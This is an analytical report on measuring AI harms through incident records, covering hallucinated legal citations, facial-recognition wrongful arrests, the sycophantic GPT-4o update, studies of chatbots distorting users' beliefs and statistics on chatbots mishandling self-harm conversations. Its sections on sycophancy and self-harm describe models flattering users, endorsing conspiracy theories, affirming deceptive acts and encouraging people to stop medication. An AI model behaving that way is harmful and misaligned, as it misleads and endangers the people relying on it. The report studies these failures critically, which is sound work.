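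Worse tools are the least likely explanation. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models in ChatGPT's free version and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations, and the best GPT-4o model from mid-2024 invented 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which was still far more accurate than the 2023 models. GPT-5.1 also came out too late in 2025 to explain most of that year's decisions. The test counted only cases that did not exist or whose names did not match their citations, so the true error rates are higher.

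The evidence for wider use is better. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More people are also going to court without a lawyer. Gizmodo reports a study in which their share of federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. In *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, MLex quotes an official at the National Center for State Courts who cautions that the study does not prove AI caused the rise, which also coincided with growing consumer debt.

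Courts are probably checking more citations too. A South Korean judge told Korea JoongAng Daily (*No precedent for this*) that judges could once trust what a brief contained, but now have to check first whether the precedent is real.

Researchers could separate these explanations by drawing a random sample of filings from each year and checking every citation in the same way, which would keep the amount of checking constant. If they also knew which filers had used AI, they could distinguish wider use from worse tools.

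### Whether the problem is now shrinking

Charlotin logged 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. But Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* uses the same database to argue that the problem is accelerating, citing 574 American cases in the first half of 2026 compared with 526 in all of 2025. Both sets of figures can be right if cases peaked early in 2026.

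The decline may also be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. By October, the database had about 940 decisions from before 2026. Adding the first quarter's 462 and about half of the second quarter's 435 gives roughly 1,630 decisions dated before mid-May. In mid-May the database held only 1,455, so he must have added about 170 of them later. If a similar number were still missing in November, adding them could erase the fall from 435 to 376. The fourth-quarter figure, which covers less than eight weeks, would be even less reliable.

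However, Charlotin's additions also slowed, from about five a day between mid-May and 10 October to three to four a day over the next six weeks. This is some evidence of a real decline, unless he spent less time searching.

### What tests of legal AI measure

Researchers can calculate an error rate from a test because they know how many questions they asked. In 2025, Magesh and colleagues published a test of commercial research tools that search legal documents before answering. According to Demir, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although some vendors had marketed them as free of hallucinations. In another study, general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of queries.

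Newer models can do much better. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested models on Thai law and checked each section they cited from memory against the statutes. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations, while some small models invented more than 20% of theirs. The best systems may almost never invent a statute, but the tools people use may be less reliable.

The 17% and the zero cannot be compared directly, because one is a share of queries and the other a share of citations, and the subjects and definitions of an error also differ. The unit matters because a long filing with many citations has more chances to include an invented one. If each citation independently had GPT-5.1's 6.57% chance of being invented, a brief with ten citations would have a 49% chance of containing at least one. At GPT-4o's 1.23%, the chance would be 12%. Errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower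 both figures.

A tool can also avoid false answers by declining to answer. Demir gave ten models 5,314 questions about what a court had cited a case for, and removed the correct option from 1,670 of them, which made "none of these" the right answer. The six ordinary language models still chose a wrong option in 38% to 86% of those 1,670. The most cautious model, Jev, which gives probabilities instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But Jev also chose "none of these" in 26% of the questions that still had a correct option, compared with less than 8% for each of the ordinary models. Which tool is better depends on how much worse a false citation is than having to look up a case unnecessarily.

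Tests measure what a tool produces, while court records contain errors that a person failed to remove and somebody else caught. A good tool with millions of careless users might therefore appear in Charlotin's database more often than a poor one used by careful lawyers.

The UA.News article *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a *Nature* report on an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the newest models almost never invented references. But a medical AI researcher quoted in the article says false references in papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

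### Arrests after a false match

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of a suspect with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones. Most or all of these faces belong to other people, so police need other evidence before making an arrest.

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), name 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. One of them, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. In June 2026 the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* put the number of known cases at 15. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls the Florida man, Robert Dillon, the fifteenth person, but he was already among Yu and Wessler's 14.

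This count has a less formal standard of proof than Charlotin's. The ACLU campaigns against police use of the technology and compiles the list itself, and a case can qualify without a court ruling that the software caused the arrest. Still, the evidence that police had the wrong person is often strong. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect, and prosecutors eventually dropped all the charges against Kimberlee Williams. Dillon's claim that police concealed evidence is still an allegation, as are the claims in undecided wrongful death suits against chatbot companies.

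Yu and Wessler say that these arrests are increasing. By date of arrest, their list has two cases from 2019, one from 2020, two a year from 2021 to 2024, and three from 2025. These counts show little sign of an increase, although recent cases may still be missing. For example, military base security detained Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case was added to the list in 2026.

### How a match stays hidden

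In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with her name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her. Yu and Wessler say police concealed their reliance on the technology from the court when applying for a warrant.

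A defendant who does not know about the software's match cannot challenge it. The case file may record only that a witness picked the defendant from a set of photographs, which looks like ordinary evidence. In at least seven of the known cases, police had put the person the software matched into such a line-up. People who plead guilty, or whose charges prosecutors quickly drop, may never learn why police suspected them.

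Known cases have reached the public through lawsuits, campaigners and journalists. The ACLU sued Detroit's police in 2021 on behalf of Robert Williams, whom officers had arrested the year before. A local television station investigated the cases of Dillon and another Florida man, Beau Burgess. Ban the Cams' *New federal lawsuit cites WESH 2 reporting on wrongful arrest* (2026) describes how the ACLU's lawsuit drew on the station's reporting. A case is therefore more likely to become known if the person finds a lawyer or a reporter.

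A false citation is easier to discover than a false match. Lawyers have to show the court any citation they rely on, and an opponent can look it up without their cooperation, whereas police can use a match without mentioning it. Hicks describes free tools that check citations against court records, but they do not cover everything, and people without a subscription to a commercial service may be unable to read some decisions. Commercial services can also make mistakes. After the *Mata* judge attached one of ChatGPT's invented cases to his ruling, Westlaw and Lexis both briefly included its full text, with links to other invented cases.

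### The reply from police and industry

Police say that officers and witnesses make the decisions. In the case of a man named Richardson, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office called the software "just one tool in a large toolbox" and noted that the victim had picked Richardson from a line-up, according to Common Dreams. Biometric Update, a trade publication, blames police bias and poor procedure for wrongful arrests.

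This is a reasonable point about responsibility, since the detectives in Kimberlee Williams's case could have checked whether she had been anywhere near Maryland. But the line-up is weaker evidence than the sheriff's office suggests, because the software selects people who look like the suspect. A witness who sees one close lookalike among less similar faces may well choose the lookalike. The arrests on the list therefore reflect combined failures by police and software, and cannot be used to measure the software's accuracy on its own.

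Police and vendors can also argue that 15 known errors are few compared with the number of searches. In an invented example, police run a million searches that lead to 15 known wrongful arrests, or one for every 67,000 searches. If only one wrongful arrest in twenty becomes known, the true number is 300, or one for every 3,300 searches. If police made 20,000 arrests after those searches, these 300 would be 1.5% of them. A defender of the technology would probably quote the first rate, but the last is the most relevant to someone just arrested because of a match.

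### A minimum, but not a rate or a ranking

Mengesha and colleagues use incident records to set a lower bound on harm. A count of confirmed failures is well suited to this because few of its entries are false. The main correction to Charlotin's database would be to remove the decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used.

At least fourteen named people have been wrongfully arrested in cases involving facial recognition. Although the total is unknown, that is enough to refute the claim, made by the technology's supporters after the ACLU sued in 2021, that Robert Williams's arrest was an isolated mistake. Counting incidents instead of people would understate the number, because the AI Incident Database groups at least eight of these arrests under a single incident in *Statewide facial recognition systems*.

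The number of confirmed cases gives no upper limit on the true number. Robert quotes Charlotin as saying, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." American federal courts had about 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, according to *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu and colleagues. Charlotin had found about 720 federal decisions by June 2026, or roughly one for every 880 pending cases. If courts had written about only one affected case in twenty, the true figure would be one affected case for every 44 pending. Charlotin could be right, but confirming his remark would require an estimate of how many cases his database misses.

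The counts also cannot show which tool is safest, for the same reasons that the AI Incident Database's counts cannot rank chatbots. Only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. ChatGPT appears in about 57, Claude in 14, and products sold specifically to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40. These entries do show that a law firm would not solve the problem just by banning ChatGPT. For facial recognition, it can be impossible even to name the product. The bank investigator never told police who had run the search that identified Kimberlee Williams.

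## User complaints about chatbots

Users can complain about a chatbot without proving anything, so complaints can arrive long before any court ruling. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. OpenAI's checks before release had not stopped the update. Users posted examples of the model endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update within a week.

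### What OpenAI knew before the release

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence that the company had when it decided to go ahead:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
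| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Their own conversations with the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' impressions. It trusted the results, which it later called the wrong decision.

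Users' ratings had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that reward the model during training. The company believes this change, combined with several others, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI then used the same kind of rating to judge the trial. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and be rated higher, so the trial was unlikely to expose the problem.

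An average rating can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose users rate 100,000 answers from each version, and approval rises from 80% to 82%. If 100 of the new version's answers encourage somebody to stop taking medication, and all 100 get a thumbs-down, they lower the approval rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI would learn more about the danger from one user's screenshot of such an answer than from the approval rate.

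### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

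It is hard to say how much of this was due to complaints. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, credit the number of people who posted about the same problem on Twitter (now X). OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanks everyone who spoke up, but neither it nor the company's longer second account gives the number of complaints or separates their influence from that of the internal data. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even 5,000 complaints would have come from one user in 100,000.

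Some of the complaints may not have been about this release. Two of the posts that Dai and colleagues cite, about worse performance on quantitative tasks, date from around 18 and 19 April, judging by their identification numbers, which is five or six days before OpenAI says the release began. The users who wrote them may have been part of the trial or unhappy with an earlier version. Users often can't tell which version of a model they are talking to, so a wave of complaints is better evidence that something is wrong than of what caused it.

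OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when trial results look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback. The new tests should make the same failure easier to catch. But OpenAI accepts that its tests will miss some problems, and it will still depend partly on users to find those that nobody thought to test for.

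### Why these complaints spread

Sycophancy was well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everyone and a screenshot of it could be funny or infuriating. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts gave a rough count of how many people agreed there was a problem. However, they did not measure how many people were harmed. Some users had deliberately given the model absurd or dangerous prompts to see what it would do, which is useful for finding faults but does not show how often they occurred in ordinary use.

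Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that they linked to ChatGPT, including "spiritual delusions". Many of these crises had gone on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. OpenAI did not respond as decisively as it had with the rollback. One obvious reason is that restoring the previous week's model can't fix such a problem. Dai and colleagues speculate that the format of the complaints also mattered, because individual stories in Reddit threads and magazine features are less convincing as evidence of a pattern.

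If this is right, the seriousness of a harm has only a limited effect on whether complaints lead to action. A fault that annoys millions of people for three days may get a faster response than one that badly harms a few hundred people over several months.

### Answers that users like

People have little reason to complain about behaviour they enjoy. The Decoder gives an example from a study of sycophancy. Somebody asked whether it was all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted answer on Reddit said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

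*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

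A preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic chatbot, and the others used one that was less ready to take their side. On seven-point scales, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others did, and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. They also rated their chatbot's answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

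The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. The comparison between models and humans also depends on whose advice is treated as normal, and the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, which the researchers say probably reflect American norms.

The 49% figure leaves the size of that gap unclear. For general advice, the preprint reports a human endorsement rate of 39% and says the models' rate was 47% higher. If that is a relative increase, the models' rate would be about 57%. But the preprint's chart seems to measure the gap in percentage points, which would make the models' rate 86%.

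Under either reading, complaints would be a poor way to detect the harm, because the user leaves the conversation satisfied. A friend who never gets an apology has more reason to complain, but probably doesn't know that a chatbot was involved.

### How users rated harmful conversations

Companies can search conversations directly instead of waiting for complaints. AI companies have done this to estimate how many conversations involve suicidal thoughts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for conversations that could weaken people's own judgement. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using the model Claude Opus 4.5 as the classifier.

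They looked for three kinds of risk. A chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, for instance by agreeing that the government is plotting against them. It might make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. The classifier found a severe risk of distorting reality in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two risks were rarer. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. These figures measure the potential for harm, as judged from the text, so the users may not have been harmed.

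Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that something had gone wrong in a sample of 1.5 million conversations. The user appeared to have adopted a false belief in about 720 conversations (0.048%) and to have acted against their own values in about 270 (0.018%). In a typical case of the latter, the user had sent a message drafted by Claude and then regretted it.

Most of the users with false beliefs still held them, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of them. Complaint records would therefore tend to include the regretted messages and miss the delusions, although the delusions were more than twice as common. Both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret something never return to the chatbot to say so.

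Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only where users had apparently acted, or made a moral judgement, against their own values. This exception is partly a result of the method, because the classifier often identified these cases from the user's expressions of regret.

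These ratings do not prove that users prefer harmful answers, because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who come to a chatbot for reassurance may also rate it generously. Cheng and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem by comparing sycophantic answers with less sycophantic ones, but they covered only brief exchanges. Despite their different weaknesses, both studies indicate that users' approval is a poor indicator of whether a conversation did harm.

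The classifier also introduces error. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe". A classifier could therefore often confuse "mild" with "moderate" and still do well on this measure.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training on preferences makes these behaviours more common. They used a preference model, which predicts which answers people would favour, to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts. Choosing answers this way did not change the share of harmful ones much. The model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not show the bias that raw thumbs-up data would suggest.

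### When the mix of complaints changes

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings.

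Better models could also produce such an increase without doing more harm. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 worrying ones and 300 in which users objected to a simple mistake. If a new model stops making those mistakes, the 300 ratings disappear and the 50 worrying conversations make up about 7% of the remaining 700, up from 5%. The same could happen in any record of complaints when a company fixes its most common fault, so a rising percentage is hard to interpret without the number of conversations behind it.

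### Testing for patterns in the reports

Dealing with complaints one at a time may resolve each case without revealing a pattern. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Researchers have found worrying trends by analysing these complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted. By contrast, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects is used to detect reactions that people report unusually often.

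Dai and colleagues want something similar for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience with it. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive, looks for patterns and acts on them. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. News-based incident databases do not qualify, because they collect separate events involving many systems. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

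Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, had already developed a statistical test for such a scheme. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. The two are related as follows:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative harm rate × relative reporting rate

The relative harm rate is a group's harm rate divided by the average for all users. The relative reporting rate is the group's number of reports per harm, also divided by the average. False reports are included, so a group that makes many of them has a higher relative reporting rate.

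Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but submit 80 of the first 400 reports, or 20%, which is twice their share of users. If teenagers file as many reports per harm as everyone else, they suffer harm at twice the average rate. If they file up to 1.25 times as many, their rate is at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times the average. If they could file twice as many, the reports are consistent with no extra risk.

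The test works even if people report only one harm in a thousand, as long as that share is similar across groups. The administrator does not need to know the share, which is a big advantage over the raw counts in earlier sections.

### Allowing for chance

Teenagers' share of the reports could also be high by luck. An administrator who checks after every new report has many chances to be misled, and even more when watching several groups. The test therefore requires a larger excess than a single check would.

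Suppose the administrator watches ten groups and accepts a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Teenagers might produce 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average, so the administrator tests whether their true share of reports is above 12.5%. After 400 reports, the simplest version of the test that fully guarantees the 10% limit needs 94 from teenagers to raise an alarm, so 80 is not enough. If their share stays at 20%, they will have submitted 200 of the first 1,000 reports, just above the 196 required. A faster version, which guarantees the limit only approximately, would have raised the alarm at 80 out of 400.

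Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Young men have a higher risk of this side effect. The researchers set the tests to flag groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The tests would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 between 22 February and 28 March 2021, after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version. This suggests that the method can be fast, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also had to multiply separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated.

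A faulty update that harms every group equally would not trigger this test. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o seems to have affected all kinds of users, so reports about it might have multiplied without any group becoming over-represented. An administrator would also have to watch the total number of reports, which depends on how willing people are to complain.

### Who reports, and how easily

The test makes three main assumptions: that the administrator knows each group's share of the users, can set a limit on how much reporting varies between groups, and receives reports that are independent of each other. Dai and colleagues say the independence assumption can be relaxed, but a large organised campaign would still distort the test's results.

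Suppose teenagers make up 10% of users and submit 40 of 400 reports. If a campaign then persuades 60 more teenagers to file reports, they account for 100 of 460, or 22%, and appear to have more than twice the average risk. The new reports may all be true, since a campaign can reach people who did not know they could complain. But they raise teenagers' relative reporting rate well above what the administrator assumed.

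There is little evidence about how common campaigns to manipulate AI reporting systems would be. Dai and colleagues (2026) cite review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product's page with hostile reviews, and an experiment in which some participants in a crowdsourcing scheme behaved adversarially. These examples show that manipulation is possible, but not how much of it a chatbot's reporting system would attract.

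The 2025 paper simulates unrepresentative reporting using real data on American mortgage applications. The aim was to identify groups whose financially healthy applicants were often refused loans. In one version, healthy applicants were the most likely to report a refusal. In another, they were the least likely, so most reports did not concern the harm being studied. With the alarm set at 1.4 times a group's expected share, the faster test flagged groups whose true risk was on average 69% above average in the first version and 47% above in the second. A more cautious test gave 77% and 68%. Unrepresentative reporting therefore weakened the results, but the tests still found groups at above-average risk. At one setting, the faster test found groups only 5% above average, but that figure is out of line with those for neighbouring settings and may be a misprint.

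Duplicate complaints are a simpler problem. If a teenager and a parent both report the same conversation, one harm is counted twice. Similarly, one medical device failure can produce several records at the FDA. Removing duplicates requires a way to identify the conversation, such as a transcript, which people may not want to share.

The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to file one. A button beside each answer would collect far more reports than a long form on a regulator's website. The extra reports do not distort comparisons between groups if the button helps everyone equally, but a form available only in English would, because it would reduce reports from people who speak other languages and could hide harm to them.

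In 2020 and 2021 the non-profit Mozilla asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Dai and colleagues, the study found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who did not speak English were the most seriously affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

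An outside organisation such as Mozilla can publish whatever it finds, but it may not know how many teenagers use a chatbot or which languages users speak, and it cannot run the test without those figures. The developer is more likely to have them and can withdraw a faulty model within days, but it can also keep the results private, as medical device makers do with their complaint files.

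## Chatbots and self-harm: one question, several answers

Some developers publish part of what they learn from users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined that figure with other sources, including two incident databases, to study how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and 2025. Depending on the measure, the problem grew several thousandfold, grew by two-thirds or shrank by almost half.

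### The question and the possible verdicts

Mengesha and colleagues begin by fixing the four parts of what they call a monitoring question:

| Part | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to the harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to be counted | The chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
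| Timeframe | The period of observation | A calendar year |

The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, which here is the number of conversations in which a US user seeks support. The risk event is a bad response, so a conversation with one counts as harm even if the user ignored it and was fine. Many of these events are therefore hazards rather than realized harms. Another analyst could limit the subject to teenagers, or make death the risk event, but would need different data.

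The researchers estimate harm and exposure for each year from the best evidence they can find, which they sort into four tiers. Tier 1 is a figure taken directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 combines several partial sources. In Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. In Tier 4, the researchers give no estimate because the range covers more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. The main self-harm estimates are all Tier 2.

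The verdict depends on whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling:

| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If the direction of either trend is unclear, the result is "unclassifiable", as it was when Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on wrongful arrests after facial recognition. The label "mitigating" can mislead, because total harm still grows if use rises faster than harm per use falls.

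### What each measure gives

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Harms in those entries, as estimated by a language model | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times as many |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times as many |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
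| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations handled badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of relevant conversations handled badly | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

The large increase in the second row comes from two entries. Because one AIID entry can describe many harms, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate a range for the number of harms in each. Of the 12 entries from 2025, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three reported safety tests. The other three were general accounts, and two of these account for nearly all of the estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

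One of those two entries was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That statistic measures exposure, because it counts people who needed a good response whether or not they got one. The software treated it as harm, which added thousands of failures to the database's total without any evidence that a chatbot had failed. The other entry described chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms.

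Mengesha and colleagues compared the software's judgements with those of human readers. On whether an entry matched the question, the software agreed with the readers at least as well as they agreed with each other (average kappa 0.81, compared with 0.68), although there were only four readers. The researchers did not report a similar check of the harm counts, where the problem arose.

The OECD's 77 entries also represent fewer separate cases. The monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so later coverage of the same death or lawsuit can become a new entry. After removing duplicates and general accounts, the researchers were left with one suicide in 2024 and three cases, with four harms, in 2025.

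These numbers are too small to establish a trend. The researchers' software is supposed to give no trend if either year has fewer than three matches, and the AIID had only two for 2024. They still call the database figures "directionally consistent" with their larger estimates. That agreement adds little support, because lawsuits and press interest could have produced the same increase.

### From weekly users to bad conversations

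Mengesha and colleagues estimate the number of relevant conversations from ChatGPT's weekly users. They scale this figure up to cover other chatbots, using OpenAI's share of web traffic to such services, and assume that 18% of users are American. This gives about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Multiplying by OpenAI's 0.15% gives 51,000 relevant conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. The totals are about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

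The researchers then use OpenAI's evaluations to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model responded badly. They assume a rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, when OpenAI updated the model. Applying these rates to all chatbots gives 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The change in harm per conversation follows from the two shares:

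2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 60%

2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million = 33%

33% ÷ 60% = 0.56

A relevant conversation was therefore 44% less likely to go badly in 2025. The paper prints this step as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which has the fraction upside down. The printed fraction equals about 1.8, which would mean that chatbots had become more dangerous. The printed answer is nearly right for the correct fraction, 1.7/3.

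The annual totals do not show how much the weekly number of bad conversations changed within 2025. The same assumptions imply about 31,000 a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025, slightly below the January 2024 level despite a sevenfold increase in users. Because the total was higher in 2025 than in 2024, a regulator who saw only the annual totals could conclude that the problem was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

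### Failure rates from deliberately hard tests

The weakest part of the estimate is the share of bad responses. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, and graded the answers automatically. The August version of GPT-5 failed 23% of the time and the October version 9%, close to the 20% and 8% that Mengesha and colleagues use. But OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If the models fail less often in ordinary conversations, the true number of bad ones could be far below 4 million.

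Journalists have misread the same figure. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI admitted its tools do not direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. The figure would apply to ordinary use only if ordinary conversations were as difficult as those in the test.

The trend could still be right if responses to ordinary and difficult conversations improved at the same rate. There is some evidence that they did for the October update. OpenAI estimates that bad responses about self-harm fell by 65% in real use, and on the difficult test they fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%.

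The 60% rate for earlier models matters more, because the 2024 figure comes entirely from it. Going from 60% to 8% would be a fall of 87%. However, clinicians who judged 630 responses to difficult conversations about self-harm found only 52% fewer bad answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, the earlier default model. If that is the right comparison and the October rate was 8%, GPT-4o's rate would have been about 17%. The share of conversations handled badly would then have fallen by 15% instead of 44%, from about 17% in 2024 to about 14% in 2025. This calculation is rough because it combines different cases and graders, but it shows how much the result depends on the 60%.

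The size of the improvement also depends on the version of the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) both compare the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations about self-harm:

| Type of conversation | Test reported in October | Test reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to self-harm | Failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% | No change, at 10.7% |
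| Instructions for self-harm | Failures fell from 19.5% to 11.0% | Failures fell from 14.2% to 5.7% |

Software graded these answers, but human experts would also have left some uncertainty, because OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. With that much disagreement, a failure rate of 8% depends partly on who does the grading.

### Extending one company's figures to every chatbot

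OpenAI published its 0.15% figure in October 2025, and it covers only ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to every chatbot and to both years. By the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for only about 60% of web traffic to the main services, so a large part of the estimate concerns companies that had published no comparable figure. Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, and its characters tend to agree with users, so its shares of relevant conversations and bad responses could both be quite different from ChatGPT's.

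The 0.15% figure also counts users rather than conversations, and one user may have several relevant conversations in a week. It includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it may miss people who seek help with suicidal thoughts but have no plan. The estimated number of relevant conversations is therefore probably too low, while the estimated share of bad responses is probably too high because the tests were difficult, and nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

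An error in the 0.15% estimate would affect the trend in harm per conversation less than the totals. If the true figure were 0.3% in both years, the numbers of relevant and bad conversations would both double, but the shares of relevant conversations that were bad would still be 60% and 33%. The trend is therefore better supported than the totals, provided the failure rates are right.

### How confident the authors are

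Mengesha and colleagues assign weights of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. To calculate these weights, they assume that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5. They draw random values from these ranges many times and classify each result. Within these ranges, harm per conversation could have fallen by about 80% or risen by about 70%.

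With these inputs, about 82% of the random draws come out as mitigating, 14% as escalating and 4% as too close to call. The researchers then move weight to "unclassifiable" according to how often the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. This cautious adjustment lowers the mitigating figure to 58.6%, so that figure is not simply the chance that chatbots became safer. It also raises the unclassifiable figure to 31.6%, although only about 4% of the draws were inconclusive.

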